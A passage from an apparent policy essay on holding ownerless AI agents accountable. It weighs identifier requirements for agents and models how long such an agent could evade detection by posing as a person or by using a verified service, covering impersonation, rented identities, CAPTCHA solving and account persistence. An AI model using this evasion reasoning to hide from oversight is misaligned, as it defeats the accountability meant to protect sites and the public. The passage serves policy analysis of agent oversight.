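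A more basic objection is that the proposals bind only those who take part, and an ownerless agent is unlikely to join a system meant to find its owner. Chan and colleagues accept that someone could use a company that doesn't issue identifiers, or run an agent without using a company at all.

The usual answer is that services can require identifiers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would start with large financial transactions and services for contacting people, where an agent could do the most harm. The requirement works if a service asks every customer for an accountable identity, as a bank does, but if it asks only agents, an ownerless agent can claim to be a person. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also suggest requiring identifiers from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, but current agents can solve many CAPTCHAs.

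People might also rent out their identities. Fewer would probably do this than rent out an anonymous proof of personhood, because the agent's misconduct would damage their reputation and an investigator would know whom to question. The agent would still be ownerless if the person who rented out their identity couldn't control it.

### Which lane hides an agent better?

Suppose an ownerless agent sells its work on 20 sites, and each site has a 1% chance of catching it on any day. If it poses as a person, each account lasts about 100 days on average. One site will probably catch it within a week, but the other 19 accounts stay open.

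An agent that works on many sites can be much easier to detect in the verified lane. If it reaches all 20 sites through one verified service, the first site to catch it can report it to the service's operator. That first report would come after about five and a half days on average, and a prompt operator could then cut off the agent's access to all 20 sites. The agent might still have its passwords and be able to return through another browser, but the operator could warn the sites about its accounts.

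This advantage depends on sites noticing the agent and operators acting on reports. Sites may be less watchful in the verified lane, because automation is no longer suspicious there. If each site's daily chance of catching the agent fell to 0.1%, the first report would come after about 50 days. If operators also acted on only one report in four, the agent would last about 200 days, twice as long as an average account in the human lane.

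Shared reporting doesn't disadvantage an agent that uses only one site. With the same 0.1% chance and a prompt operator, it would last about 1,000 days in the verified lane, compared with 100 days posing as a person, and it wouldn't have to maintain a disguise. A quiet agent that pays its bills and sells honest work on one marketplace could therefore be safer as a verified service's customer, particularly if the service knows little about who its customers are.

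Once someone starts investigating, an agent is usually worse off in the verified lane than in disguise. The lane's operator can search past payments and logins for the agent's other accounts, while a site that catches a disguised agent may have only the IP address of a stranger's home connection. The operator's search might never find an owner, but it could find other copies of the agent.
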